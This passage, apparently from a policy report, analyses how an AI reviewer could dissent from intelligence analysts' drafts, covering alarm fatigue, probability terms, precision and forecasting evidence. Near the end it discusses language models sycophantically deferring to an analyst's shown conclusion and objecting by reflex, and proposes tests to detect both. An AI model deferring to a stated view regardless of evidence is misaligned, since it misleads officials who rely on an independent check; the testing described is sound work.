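where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. An aid that sounds for 75% of real problems and 25% of harmless cases scores 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35. The AI system that looked 78% reliable scores only 1.1, so by this measure it falls short. The break-even point also depends on what mistakes cost and what else people have to do, so the laboratory figure is at best a rough guide for an intelligence office.

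People can underuse good aids as well. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, volunteers decided whether a signal was present, sometimes with an automated aid that provided a verdict and a level of certainty. The aid had a d′ of 3, which means about 93% accuracy when signals and non-signals are equally common and the aid isn't biased toward either answer. The volunteers combined the aid's verdicts with their own judgment so badly that they did little better than the least efficient strategy the researchers had modelled. Pairs of people working together combined their judgments much more efficiently. An agency therefore can't count on its readers to work out for themselves how much to trust an AI dissenter.

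### An adviser that sometimes says nothing

In most of these studies, the number of false alarms rises with the total number of alarms, so it is hard to tell whether people tire of all warnings or only of false ones. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in an experiment where the AI's advice was always sound.

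The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 455, after excluding those who failed attention, comprehension or bot checks. Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to take or how to manage debts. Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and then kept or changed their choice, but never found out whether they had been right.

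One group learned at the start that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise only when its input seemed likely to help. The first two decisions were the same for both groups. The researchers then picked two of the next four decisions at random. On those two, the second group saw "No advice available", while the first group received a recommendation for the alternative good option, which was sound but often unnecessary. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended to every participant a good option that differed from their own choice, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

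Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% of those with the constant adviser switched, compared with 53.3% of those with the selective one. Among everyone else, the selective adviser did slightly worse, with 68.1% switching compared with 73.4% for the constant adviser. That second difference could be chance, but the two groups differed significantly in how they responded to the advisers (p = 0.016).

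The silences seem to have kept the confident participants from losing interest in advice, rather than making them keener on it. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases in which these participants had first chosen a bad option. Before the selective adviser first stayed silent, or the constant adviser first made an unnecessary recommendation, participants accepted advice from the two at similar rates, 61% for the selective adviser and 57% for the constant one. Afterwards acceptance rose slightly to 67% for the selective adviser and fell to 41% for the constant one. The comparison rests on only 182 answers. The later gap between the advisers is statistically significant, but the constant adviser's fall to 41% is not quite.

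Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. A confident person has to weigh each recommendation against her own view, so fewer recommendations mean less work. Self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.1 on a five-point scale with the selective adviser and 2.6 with the other, while the remaining participants reported 2.8 with either. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise in experts' acceptance, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

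Irritation could partly explain this. The constant adviser sometimes urged people to swap one good option for another, which is close to what Sherman Kent called captious dissent. The researchers found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement were less willing to accept advice later, but there were so few experts that the test could easily have missed a link.

The participants were members of the public who spent about fifteen minutes on hypothetical choices. The effect depended on how skilled they thought they were, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on how often their first answers were right. Analysts are also confident in their skill, so it is reasonable to expect that experienced ones would tire of a reviewer that comments on everything, even if its comments are sound. Officials who read the finished paper usually know less about the subject than its drafter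 does, so they may react more like the less confident participants.

The experiment can't show how often an AI reviewer should stay silent. The AI in the experiment withheld its advice on two decisions out of eight, whereas a reviewer would say nothing about most drafts. A reviewer that read a draft and raised no objection would also appear to agree with it, while the message "No advice available" gives no hint of the AI's view. An analyst who accepts an objection has to rewrite a judgment and explain the change to colleagues, which is much harder than clicking on another option.

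### Objections that make people look again

Someone can reject an objection and still gain from having checked, a benefit that acceptance rates don't measure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found some evidence of this among 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician worked on paper through four to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, choosing a combination of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

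The physicians had AI advice on all but one of their cases. Depending on their group, they saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. The advice was often poor. Physicians given a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, far more often than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. Physicians working without AI chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.077).

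Physicians often managed this by adapting the AI's recommendation. A physician might accept the AI's plan for fluids but change its plan for the blood pressure drugs. When the AI's plan was poor, these adapted plans were far more likely to be top-rated than plans that ignored it altogether.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected AI recommendation led physicians to reassess the patient, but there is little direct evidence for this. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, seven said the AI had made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it. One of them felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The recommendation also misled physicians. Those who saw it chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those without AI, and the study did not detect a weaker effect when the treatment was bad.

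The list of options to avoid was most like a bare objection. Physicians who received it did worst, choosing a top-rated treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those given a single recommendation, though not less often than those without AI. Twenty-three of them commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. An AI reviewer would probably help more by giving its own estimate, such as a 70% chance of a coup, than by only saying that the draft was overconfident.

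If a mistaken objection sometimes leads an analyst to improve her draft, the attention she gives it is not entirely wasted, and precision understates the reviewer's value. That benefit may not last, however. The physicians saw six cases at most and typically spent nearly two minutes on each, so nobody knows whether they would still have been reassessing patients after the hundredth recommendation. Some designers try to protect users' attention by grading their warnings, as with an AI tool in Nairobi clinics.

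### Crying wolf in strategic warning

American intelligence agencies have also tried rationing warnings. The October 1973 war surprised them, and they then failed to warn of India's nuclear test in May 1974. That August Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, complained that important intelligence too often failed to reach him or the President. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, responded with the Alert Memorandum, which he used only to tell senior officials explicitly that he was warning them. Marchio notes in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that the daily bulletin might cover 15 or 20 situations, while an Alert Memorandum was meant to focus officials on one.

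The agencies issued 15 Alert Memoranda in the first year. In July 1975 the staff of General Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told interviewers that he personally read all of them. His staff said the memoranda seldom contained anything new but focused his attention on a particular trouble spot. They thought the number was about right and expected the memoranda to "quickly lose their impact" if there were many more. An official review that August, based on interviews with the people who wrote and read the memoranda, also found no serious overuse.

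This was an informed guess about dilution, since nobody tested it by sending General Brown more. An AI reviewer that filed 200 dissents a month would reach 15 in a little over two days, though sending them to drafters would be less of an imposition than sending them to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

Colby conceded in his memoirs that the memoranda included "a certain number of 'Wolf' cries" along with many solid warnings. Marchio gives no count of either, so the share that were false alarms is unknown, and he reports no sign that officials had begun to ignore the memoranda. The warnings stopped because Colby left in 1976, the other main supporters of the system moved on, and the agencies were occupied with congressional investigations. The agencies issued no Alert Memoranda between August 1976 and late 1978, while unrest was growing in Iran, and in November 1978 the press reported that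 President Carter had criticised their failure to predict crises. They then began issuing memoranda again and had produced 23 by the winter of 1981.

Colby also wrote that officials had taken some of the warnings seriously enough to prevent the predicted events, which he called "not a statistically satisfying effect". A warning that averts a crisis looks like a false alarm afterwards, because the predicted event doesn't happen. Anyone who scored an AI reviewer's dissents would have the same problem. Suppose a draft calls an attack unlikely, the reviewer dissents, and officials act on the dissent and deter the attack. A score based only on whether the attack happened would count the dissent as a mistake.

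## Deciding what counts as a disagreement

Officials decided case by case what deserved an Alert Memorandum, but an AI reviewer needs a rule it can apply 2,000 times a month. It should split each draft into separate judgments, assess the question behind each judgment without seeing the draft's answer, and then compare its assessment with the draft.

### Splitting the draft into judgments

Suppose a draft reads: "The government is likely to survive the winter, though a coup remains possible and would probably bring hardliners to power." That sentence contains three judgments, about the government's survival, the chance of a coup and who would rule after one. The system might agree with the first two and disagree with the third, so it has to compare each one separately with its own view.

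To compare a judgment, the system needs an event, a deadline and a likelihood. Analysts are supposed to supply much the same under the ODNI standards (Intelligence Community Directive 203), but drafts don't always comply. In the example, the coup is only "possible". In a CIA survey, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean but not on "possible". The system should ask the drafter to replace such a word with a term from the directive's scale. It may have to ask often, since an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts seldom consult the scale. A flat statement, such as "Iraq has chemical weapons", doesn't give a likelihood either, but most readers would take it as almost certain, so the system can treat it as 95–99%.

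### Why the system should not see the draft's answer first

People and AI systems make better use of each other when they form their views separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining them, using more than 41,000 human decisions on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises a person, who then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. The researchers simulated the alternative using answers that people had given without AI. It was more accurate than the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

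The gain came from how people handled disagreement, which arose in about a third of cases. When the AI was right and the person wrong, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person right, advised people kept their answer 80% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

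So the tiebreaker gains 37 points when the AI is right and loses 33 when it is wrong, which means it helps only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In these datasets, the AI was right in about 62%. A reviewer with a precision of 25%, like the one in the earlier example that objects freely, would be well below 47%, so a second analyst's vote would do more harm than good. Independence is still worth having in that case, because nobody can measure how often the AI is right on its own if its answers partly copy the drafts.

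AI systems sometimes copy a judgment they have been shown. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an earlier program had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. GPT-4.1 also rechecked messages that the program had classified correctly, but with wrong labels attached. It switched to the wrong label in 17 of the 167 cases that it got right without one. Telling the model to disregard the label helped in this task but not in a separate scoring task, so removing the draft's conclusion is safer than telling the system to ignore it.

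Newer models resist meaningless suggestions better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found that random numbers barely moved the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions for a fair test. But when models were asked which of two options was better for someone, all six model configurations gave probabilities that differed by more than five points depending on which option a well-informed adviser had recommended.

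A sensible forecaster would give an analyst's draft some weight, because it is informed advice from a specialist. But if the system does so, an official who sees that the system and the analyst agree will count the analyst's opinion twice.

Deleting a draft's conclusion may not hide it from the system. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) studied AI forecasts of whether cancer trials would run to completion. A seemingly background detail, the number of patients enrolled, helped reveal the outcome because, for a trial that had stopped early, it counted only the patients who had joined by then. A draft's title, its choice of reports or an older paper on the same subject could similarly reveal the draft's conclusion. The system should therefore get a neutral question, such as "Will the government fall before 1 March?", and the underlying reports instead of the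 drafter's summary.

After recording its answer, the system can read the draft's argument. If the drafter relied on a report that the system lacked, the system may have good reason to change its answer. The agency should keep both answers so that it can tell whether the system responded to new information or deferred to the drafter.

### Disagreements and corrections

A draft can differ from the system's assessment by assigning a different probability, placing more or less confidence in the evidence, omitting an alternative explanation, or containing an error in sourcing or logic. Comments that are merely captious, in Kent's sense, fit none of these categories.

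The agency can sort the rest by asking whether a reader who accepted the point would believe something different about the world. If so, the point is a disagreement. If it would only improve the paper, it is a correction, which goes back to the drafter and doesn't count towards the dissent rate.

| Difference | How to measure it | When it is a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Distance from the nearest edge of the draft's range | When the system's estimate is clearly outside the range |
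| Confidence in the evidence | Number of levels apart (low, moderate, high) | When one is high and the other low, for a stated reason |
| Missing alternative | The system's probability for the alternative | When the draft's range leaves too little room for it |
| Sourcing or logic fault | Check of each claim against the report it cites | Only when the probability differs too |

Confidence is the hardest of these to compare, because the agencies don't agree on what it means. A 2019 research paper released by ODNI (2024) found that they used different criteria for the three levels and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". A gap of one level may therefore reflect only different definitions, but a gap between high and low is more serious. Suppose the draft and the system both put the probability of an attack at 65%, but the system has found that the draft's three sources all got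 their information from one informant. Officials should know that a single new report could overturn the judgment.

The system's own confidence ratings also need care. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested how language models settle conflicts between sources. Most models did worse when they had to go by the sources' stated reliability rather than their recency.

Directive 203 says analyzing alternatives is particularly important when a major judgment involves significant uncertainty, when the subject is complex, as in forecasting trends, or when an unlikely event could have a high impact. Analysts should discuss matters such as the alternative's likelihood, the assumptions behind it and what it would mean for American interests. They should also list indicators, which are developments that would make the alternative more or less likely.

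Suppose a draft says that troops near a border are very likely there for an exercise, and doesn't mention that they might be preparing to invade. "Very likely" means 80–95%, which leaves at most 20% for every other explanation. If the system puts the probability of an invasion at 10%, its estimate is consistent with the draft's, and adding the missing possibility is a correction, though an important one given the possible impact. If it puts the probability at 30%, it disagrees with the draft, because that is more than the 20% the draft leaves.

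The same applies to faults of sourcing and logic. A draft might state that troops have moved when the report it cites says only that they received orders to move. If the system has read the report correctly and still finds an attack likely, the drafter only needs to correct the sentence. If the system's estimate falls outside the draft's range, the system disagrees about probability, and the misreading helps to explain why.

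### Measuring a gap in probability

The directive gives two sets of terms for the same seven ranges. The table's last column converts each range into *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | −4.60 to −2.94 |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | −2.94 to −1.39 |
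| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | −1.39 to −0.20 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 0.20 to 1.39 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 1.39 to 2.94 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 2.94 to 4.60 |

Suppose the draft calls an attack "likely", meaning 55% to 80%, and the system puts the probability at 35%. The gap is between 20 and 45 percentage points, depending on which figure the drafter had in mind. Measuring from 55%, the nearest edge of the range, is fairer because she could otherwise reply that she had meant 55%. In log odds, 35% is −0.62 and 55% is 0.20, so the gap is 0.82.

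The gap between two people's log odds measures how differently they must be reading the evidence. By Bayes' rule, if two people start out agreeing and one of them then sees evidence that is 2.3 times as probable if an attack is coming as if it isn't, their log odds will differ by 0.82. Moving from 45% to 55% takes a ratio of only 1.5, which is a gap of 0.40. Moving from 2% to 10% is a smaller change in percentage points, but it takes a ratio of 5.4, which is a gap of 1.7.

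The move from 2% to 10% may also matter more in practice. An official who would evacuate an embassy at a 5% risk of attack would stay at 2% and leave at 10%, but would already have left at 45%. Log odds can mislead too. A move from 0.01% to 0.1% is a gap of 2.30, but few decisions would depend on it. The system should record the gap both ways and consider the stakes later.

Small gaps at the edge of a range shouldn't count as disagreements by either measure. If the draft says "very likely", which starts at 80%, and the system estimates 78%, they differ by only two points. A Cipher Brief writer who had sat through debates over "likely" and "very likely" thought the customer gained little from the distinction. A sensible minimum gap is the amount by which the system's own estimates vary for no good reason. Whether the system's 35% is credible depends on its calibration, which needs a separate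 check.

### Discarding disagreements that don't last

Current models usually give similar answers when someone repeats the same question. Fezzi asked four models the same questions about 150 trials six times, and a typical forecast varied by about two points. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on about a fifth of the trials. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variation was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. Small, older models can be much noisier. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B differed by six points on average, and 12% of its forecasts crossed 50% from one run to the other.

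Rewording an AI's instructions can change its judgments more than rerunning the same instructions does. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade texts under five versions of the same instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the instructions stayed identical and 0.24 when the wording changed. In earlier studies, rewording instructions for human graders lowered kappa by only about 0.1. Most of the models were old by the standards of late 2026, and grading a text is different from forecasting a coup, so an agency would have to measure the effect on its own system.

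The way a question presents an outcome can also affect the answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven models changed their advice when the same odds were presented as possible losses instead of gains, and the changes were larger than the variation between repeated runs. An AI reviewer might similarly judge a government's chances differently when asked whether it will fall than when asked whether it will survive.

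*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes testing for this by asking both questions and checking whether the answers add up to 100%. If the system gives a 35% chance that the government falls and a 55% chance that it survives, the second answer implies a 45% chance that it falls. Averaging 35% and 45% in log odds gives about 40%.

The order in which a model reads its sources has less predictable effects. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favoured the document it read first in all ten conditions, but minor changes of wording made the strength of this bias vary about fivefold. Models in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* generally did better when the most recent source came last. No fixed adjustment would correct for both patterns, so the agency has to test the effect by varying the order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific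 Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a simple version of this test, placing the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh and tenth among neutral items and comparing the resulting probabilities.

As a practical check, the system could assess each question five times in separate sessions, varying the wording, the order of the evidence and whether it asks the question or its opposite. It would keep a disagreement only if at least four of the five estimates fell outside the draft's range on the same side. If the draft says "likely", estimates of 31%, 35%, 38%, 42% and 58% would pass, and the system would report the median, 38%. Estimates of 35%, 48%, 52%, 61% and 66% would fail.

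The sessions need to be separate because asking for several estimates in one answer is unreliable. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates at once increased one kind of error by about 11 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and reduced it by about four in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Suppose chance alone would push a single estimate out of range for 10% of the 1,800 correct drafts. Assessing each draft once would then produce 180 false disagreements a month. The four-out-of-five rule would reduce that to fewer than one if the five estimates varied independently. But they come from the same model, so they would not be independent, and more false disagreements would remain. Repeating the assessment also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

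Subasic and colleagues tested a similar filter that kept a grade only when more than half of the five wordings agreed on it. Averaging all five gave a correlation with human grades of 0.54 on two datasets, and the filter raised it to 0.63 on one but only 0.55 on the other. Some of the gain may have come from dropping hard cases, because no grade won a majority in 41% of the cases that called for more than a yes or no. An AI reviewer would lose some correct objections in the same way, mostly on close questions.

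### Merging disagreements that share a premise

Several disagreements can come from a single difference of opinion. Suppose a paper assumes that the head of the army is loyal to the president, but the system thinks he is wavering. It may then disagree with the paper about the risk of a coup, the response to protests and the date of the next election. Sending three objections would make the drafter answer the same argument three times.

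The system can find such groups by repeating its assessments on the assumption that the draft's premise is true. If all three gaps close when it assumes the general is loyal, it should merge them into one disagreement about his loyalty and list the judgments that depend on it. If the gap over the election date remains, that disagreement has another cause and should stay separate. These groups are easier to find because analysts are supposed to state any assumption that is the linchpin of an argument, under Directive 203.

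The system should also merge disagreements across papers. If next week's paper again assumes that the general is loyal, the disagreement is the same as before, and the system should raise it again only if it has new evidence.

Counting disagreements separately when they share a premise can also distort the system's record. Suppose the system registers 60 disagreements in a month. Twelve rest on the same mistaken belief about the general and are all wrong, and half of the other 48 are right. The system's accuracy is 40% (24 of 60) if the agency counts every disagreement, but 49% (24 of 49) if it merges the 12 into one. The merged figure is a better guide to how often the system's separate ideas are right, but the agency should keep the 12 individual results on file, because a coup can happen even if the general stays loyal.

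## Checking whether the system is right when it disagrees

If an AI reviewer gets 85% of judgments right and the analysts get 90% right, most of the reviewer's disagreements with them will be its own mistakes. Before letting the system dissent, an agency has to find out how often the system is right when it disagrees, because that rate may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

### From accuracy to precision

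Suppose every judgment answers a yes-or-no question and the system's errors are independent of the drafters'. Of the month's 2,000 drafts, 200 are wrong. The system answers 85% of those 200 questions correctly, so it correctly objects 170 times. It also gets 15% of the other 1,800 wrong, so it wrongly objects 270 times. It is right in 170 of its 440 disagreements, a precision of 39%.

In general, if a is the share of drafts that are right and s is the share of the system's own answers that are right,

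precision = s(1 − a) ÷ [s(1 − a) + a(1 − s)].

Here s(1 − a) is the chance that only the system is right, and a(1 − s) is the chance that only the draft is. Cases where both are right or both are wrong drop out, because on a yes-or-no question they produce no disagreement. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the odds that the system is right in a disagreement:

odds = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)].

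The system's odds of being right are 5.7 to 1 and the draft's are 9 to 1, so when they disagree, the odds that the system is right are 5.7 ÷ 9, or 0.63 to 1. The system will be right in most disagreements only if it is more accurate than the drafts. At 95% accuracy, its overall odds are 19 to 1, and it is right in 68% of disagreements.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a deceptive informant can fool both the analyst and the machine. If both are wrong together on a share c of all judgments,

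precision = (1 − a − c) ÷ [(1 − a − c) + (1 − s − c)].

| System's accuracy | Both wrong together | Disagreements a month | System right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.5% (independent errors) | 440 | 170 | 39% | 85% |
| 85% | 5% | 300 | 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.5% (independent errors) | 280 | 190 | 68% | 95% |
| 95% | 3% | 180 | 140 | 78% | 70% |

Shared errors lower the precision of a system that is less accurate than the drafts and raise the precision of one that is more accurate. They lower recall in both cases, because the system accepts every wrong draft whose mistake it shares.

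A second AI model may not catch those mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from a forecasting website and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for all three models. Spiro also found that people's forecasts from before ChatGPT's release were biased on similar subjects to the models' forecasts. That comparison covers only five subjects, so it is weak evidence that analysts and models share biases. An agency can measure the overlap directly by counting how often the draft and the system were both wrong.

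### How accurate analysts are

The best evidence on the accuracy of intelligence forecasts is Mandel and Barnes (2014), *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, which scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened, or 50% or less to one that didn't.

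If American drafts were as good, the 85% system's precision would fall from 39% to 27%. But 94% probably overstates the analysts' accuracy. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened, and left out others because their wording was too vague to translate into a number. They also scored only unconditional forecasts. Of the 3,881 judgments they started with, 15% were conditional ("if the president resigns, the army is likely to take over") and 25% explained past or current events. A study like this would not have scored the judgment that Iraq had chemical weapons in 2002, because it wasn't a forecast.

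Analysts did somewhat worse on questions experts rated as harder, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts. Of these, 2,013 used terms such as "likely" that the researchers could convert into numbers. Those 2,013 were also accurate, and the prominent key judgments were as good as the rest.

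In both studies the analysts were underconfident. Events they put at 75% happened more often than that, and in the first study a correction that changed 75% to 90% brought the forecasts much closer to what happened. A well-calibrated AI reviewer would therefore often say "very likely" where such analysts had said "likely". Counting right and wrong answers misses this kind of disagreement, because the reviewer and the analysts both expect the event.

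The agency should therefore also compare *Brier scores*. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and one who always answers 50% averages 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074.

A reviewer that mainly looked for overconfidence would make analysts like these less accurate. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) raise this concern about the profession's existing remedies for bias in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. They argue that agencies adopted many of these remedies untested, on the authority of respected insiders, and that some may be making analysis worse.

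### How accurate language models are

The best AI forecasters now match the best human ones on ordinary forecasting questions. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In the latest results (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026), the professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

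That parity applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an agency can't assume that any system it buys will forecast as well as the leaders. Average scores also don't show how often each side does better. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found the two teams statistically level over 99 questions, but the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of them. The bots made up the difference with large wins on some questions.

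ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges the first limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

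ForecastBench gives most forecasters a recent prediction-market price or a similar crowd forecast for half of its questions. A forecaster can repeat that number or depart from it, so the scores indicate whether departing from it improves accuracy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by repeating the number. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi, and the superforecasters both scored better than they would have by repeating it. Most systems that disagreed with a good existing forecast made it worse, but a few of the best appear to have improved it.

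The odds formula implies that a system exactly as accurate as the analysts would be right in half of its disagreements with them. Nobody has published a comparison of AI systems with intelligence analysts on the same classified questions. Brier scores from different sets of questions don't show who is better, because some sets are harder. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers still need to learn how far AI's success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts. Conditional and explanatory judgments made up 40% of the Canadian total.

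### A weaker forecaster can still improve a draft

The system is still useful at 39% precision. In the running example, 39% of the drafts it disputes are wrong, compared with 2% of the drafts it accepts (30 of 1,560).

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found the same effect in real forecasts. Four open language models independently forecast 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two sources improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%.

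Tiwari and colleagues start from a simple adjustment, which moves the existing forecast part of the way towards the model's:

new forecast = g + λ(f − g),

where g is the existing forecast, f is the model's and λ is the fraction of the distance to move. Let d = f − g be the disagreement and e = g − y the existing forecast's error, where y is the outcome. The λ that gives the lowest Brier score is

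λ = −(average of d × e) ÷ (average of d²).

The weight λ is above zero only if the system's disagreements point, on average, in the opposite direction from the existing forecast's errors, however large the disagreements are. When both sides answer yes or no, λ equals the precision, because d × e is −1 when the system is right (d and e are equal and opposite) and 0 when the draft is right (e is 0). A reader who knows only that the system is right in 39% of its disagreements should therefore move 39% of the way from the draft's answer to the system's.

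The models' forecasts deserved more weight where fewer people had contributed to the existing forecast. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the models' combined weight averaged 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. An AI reviewer might likewise add more to one analyst's first draft than to an estimate that a dozen agencies have debated. But the study used fairly old models without access to search, and in a later test on 1,173 new questions the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

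### What the system's confidence is worth

The system's stated confidence is a partial guide to which of its disagreements the agency should believe. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorted AI forecasts of football matches by the models' stated confidence. The models picked the right result 49.8% of the time in the least confident group and 73.1% of the time in the most confident group.

A model's stated probabilities can be badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of solving each. Its estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of 87, but it solved nine at most. It was still more likely to solve the conjectures it rated highest.

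Calibration also varies with the task. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average gap of only two to three percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. Every model tested, including those two, had a gap of between 16 and 31 points when judging whether a future scientific advance was feasible.

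A system can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be far too confident when it disagrees. Suppose the 85% system attaches 85% confidence to every answer. It is right in 98% of the 1,560 cases where it agrees with the draft, but in only 39% of the 440 where it disagrees. An agency that tested calibration on all 2,000 judgments together would find it perfect and miss the overconfidence in the disagreements.

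Tiwari and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying the questions on which it would beat the existing forecast. Models are probably most confident on easy questions, where the existing forecast is usually right too. The model's track record was a better guide. Given one question where the model won and one where it lost, ranking them by its track record put the win higher 68% of the time.

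### Agreeing too readily and objecting too readily

A system may accept a draft's view because an analyst holds it, which is a form of *sycophancy*, or it may object because its instructions tell it to look for faults. Researchers have measured the tendency to agree in several ways. In Jhang's experiments, an adviser's recommendation was enough to shift the models' answers. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the existing forecast, the improvement the models could add to it fell by about half. Good Judgment points to a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it had seen.

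Some of this deference is reasonable, since a market price is good evidence. But a reviewer that defers does little for the agency, even if it does so for good reasons. Suppose the 85% system defers in half of its disagreements, regardless of who is right. It then makes 85 correct objections and 135 mistaken ones. Precision is still 39%, but recall falls from 85% to about 43%.

There is less direct evidence on reflexive objection. In experiments by Subasic and colleagues, merely rewording a model's instructions changed many of its verdicts. Adding "find the weaknesses in this draft" is a much bigger change than most rewordings, which suggests that reflexive objection could be a serious problem. If that instruction made the system object to one in ten of the drafts it would otherwise have accepted, it would add 156 objections a month, only three of them correct. Precision would fall from 39%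 to 29%, while recall would barely rise.

An agency can test for both biases with questions whose answers it already knows. It would ask the system each question in three ways: neutrally, with an analyst's conclusion attached, and with an instruction to criticise that conclusion. Some of the attached conclusions should be false. If the system accepts false conclusions that it rejected when asked neutrally, it is deferring. If the instruction to criticise makes it reject true conclusions that it had reached by itself, it is objecting by reflex.

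The agency should count disagreements from the neutral version. Once the system has recorded a different answer, the agency can ask it for criticism to get the best statement of the objection. The agency should also repeat the test after each update, because training a system on analysts' approval can make it more agreeable.

### Testing the system on its disagreements

The agency should merge disagreements that share a premise, then record for each one the subject, when the outcome is due, the range given in the draft, the system's estimate before it saw the draft, and the outcome once it is known. Some of the cases can come from past questions if the test hides all later information from the system.

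Sorting disagreements by how far ahead the forecast looks matters because the system and the analysts may not lose accuracy at the same rate as that distance grows. *LEAP* (2026) reports that AI forecasting gets harder as the gap between the evidence and the outcome lengthens. Mandel and Barnes found no difference in analysts' accuracy between forecasts due within six months and those due later, up to about a year. If both findings hold in the agency's own work, the system will be wrong in a larger share of its disagreements on distant questions than on near ones.

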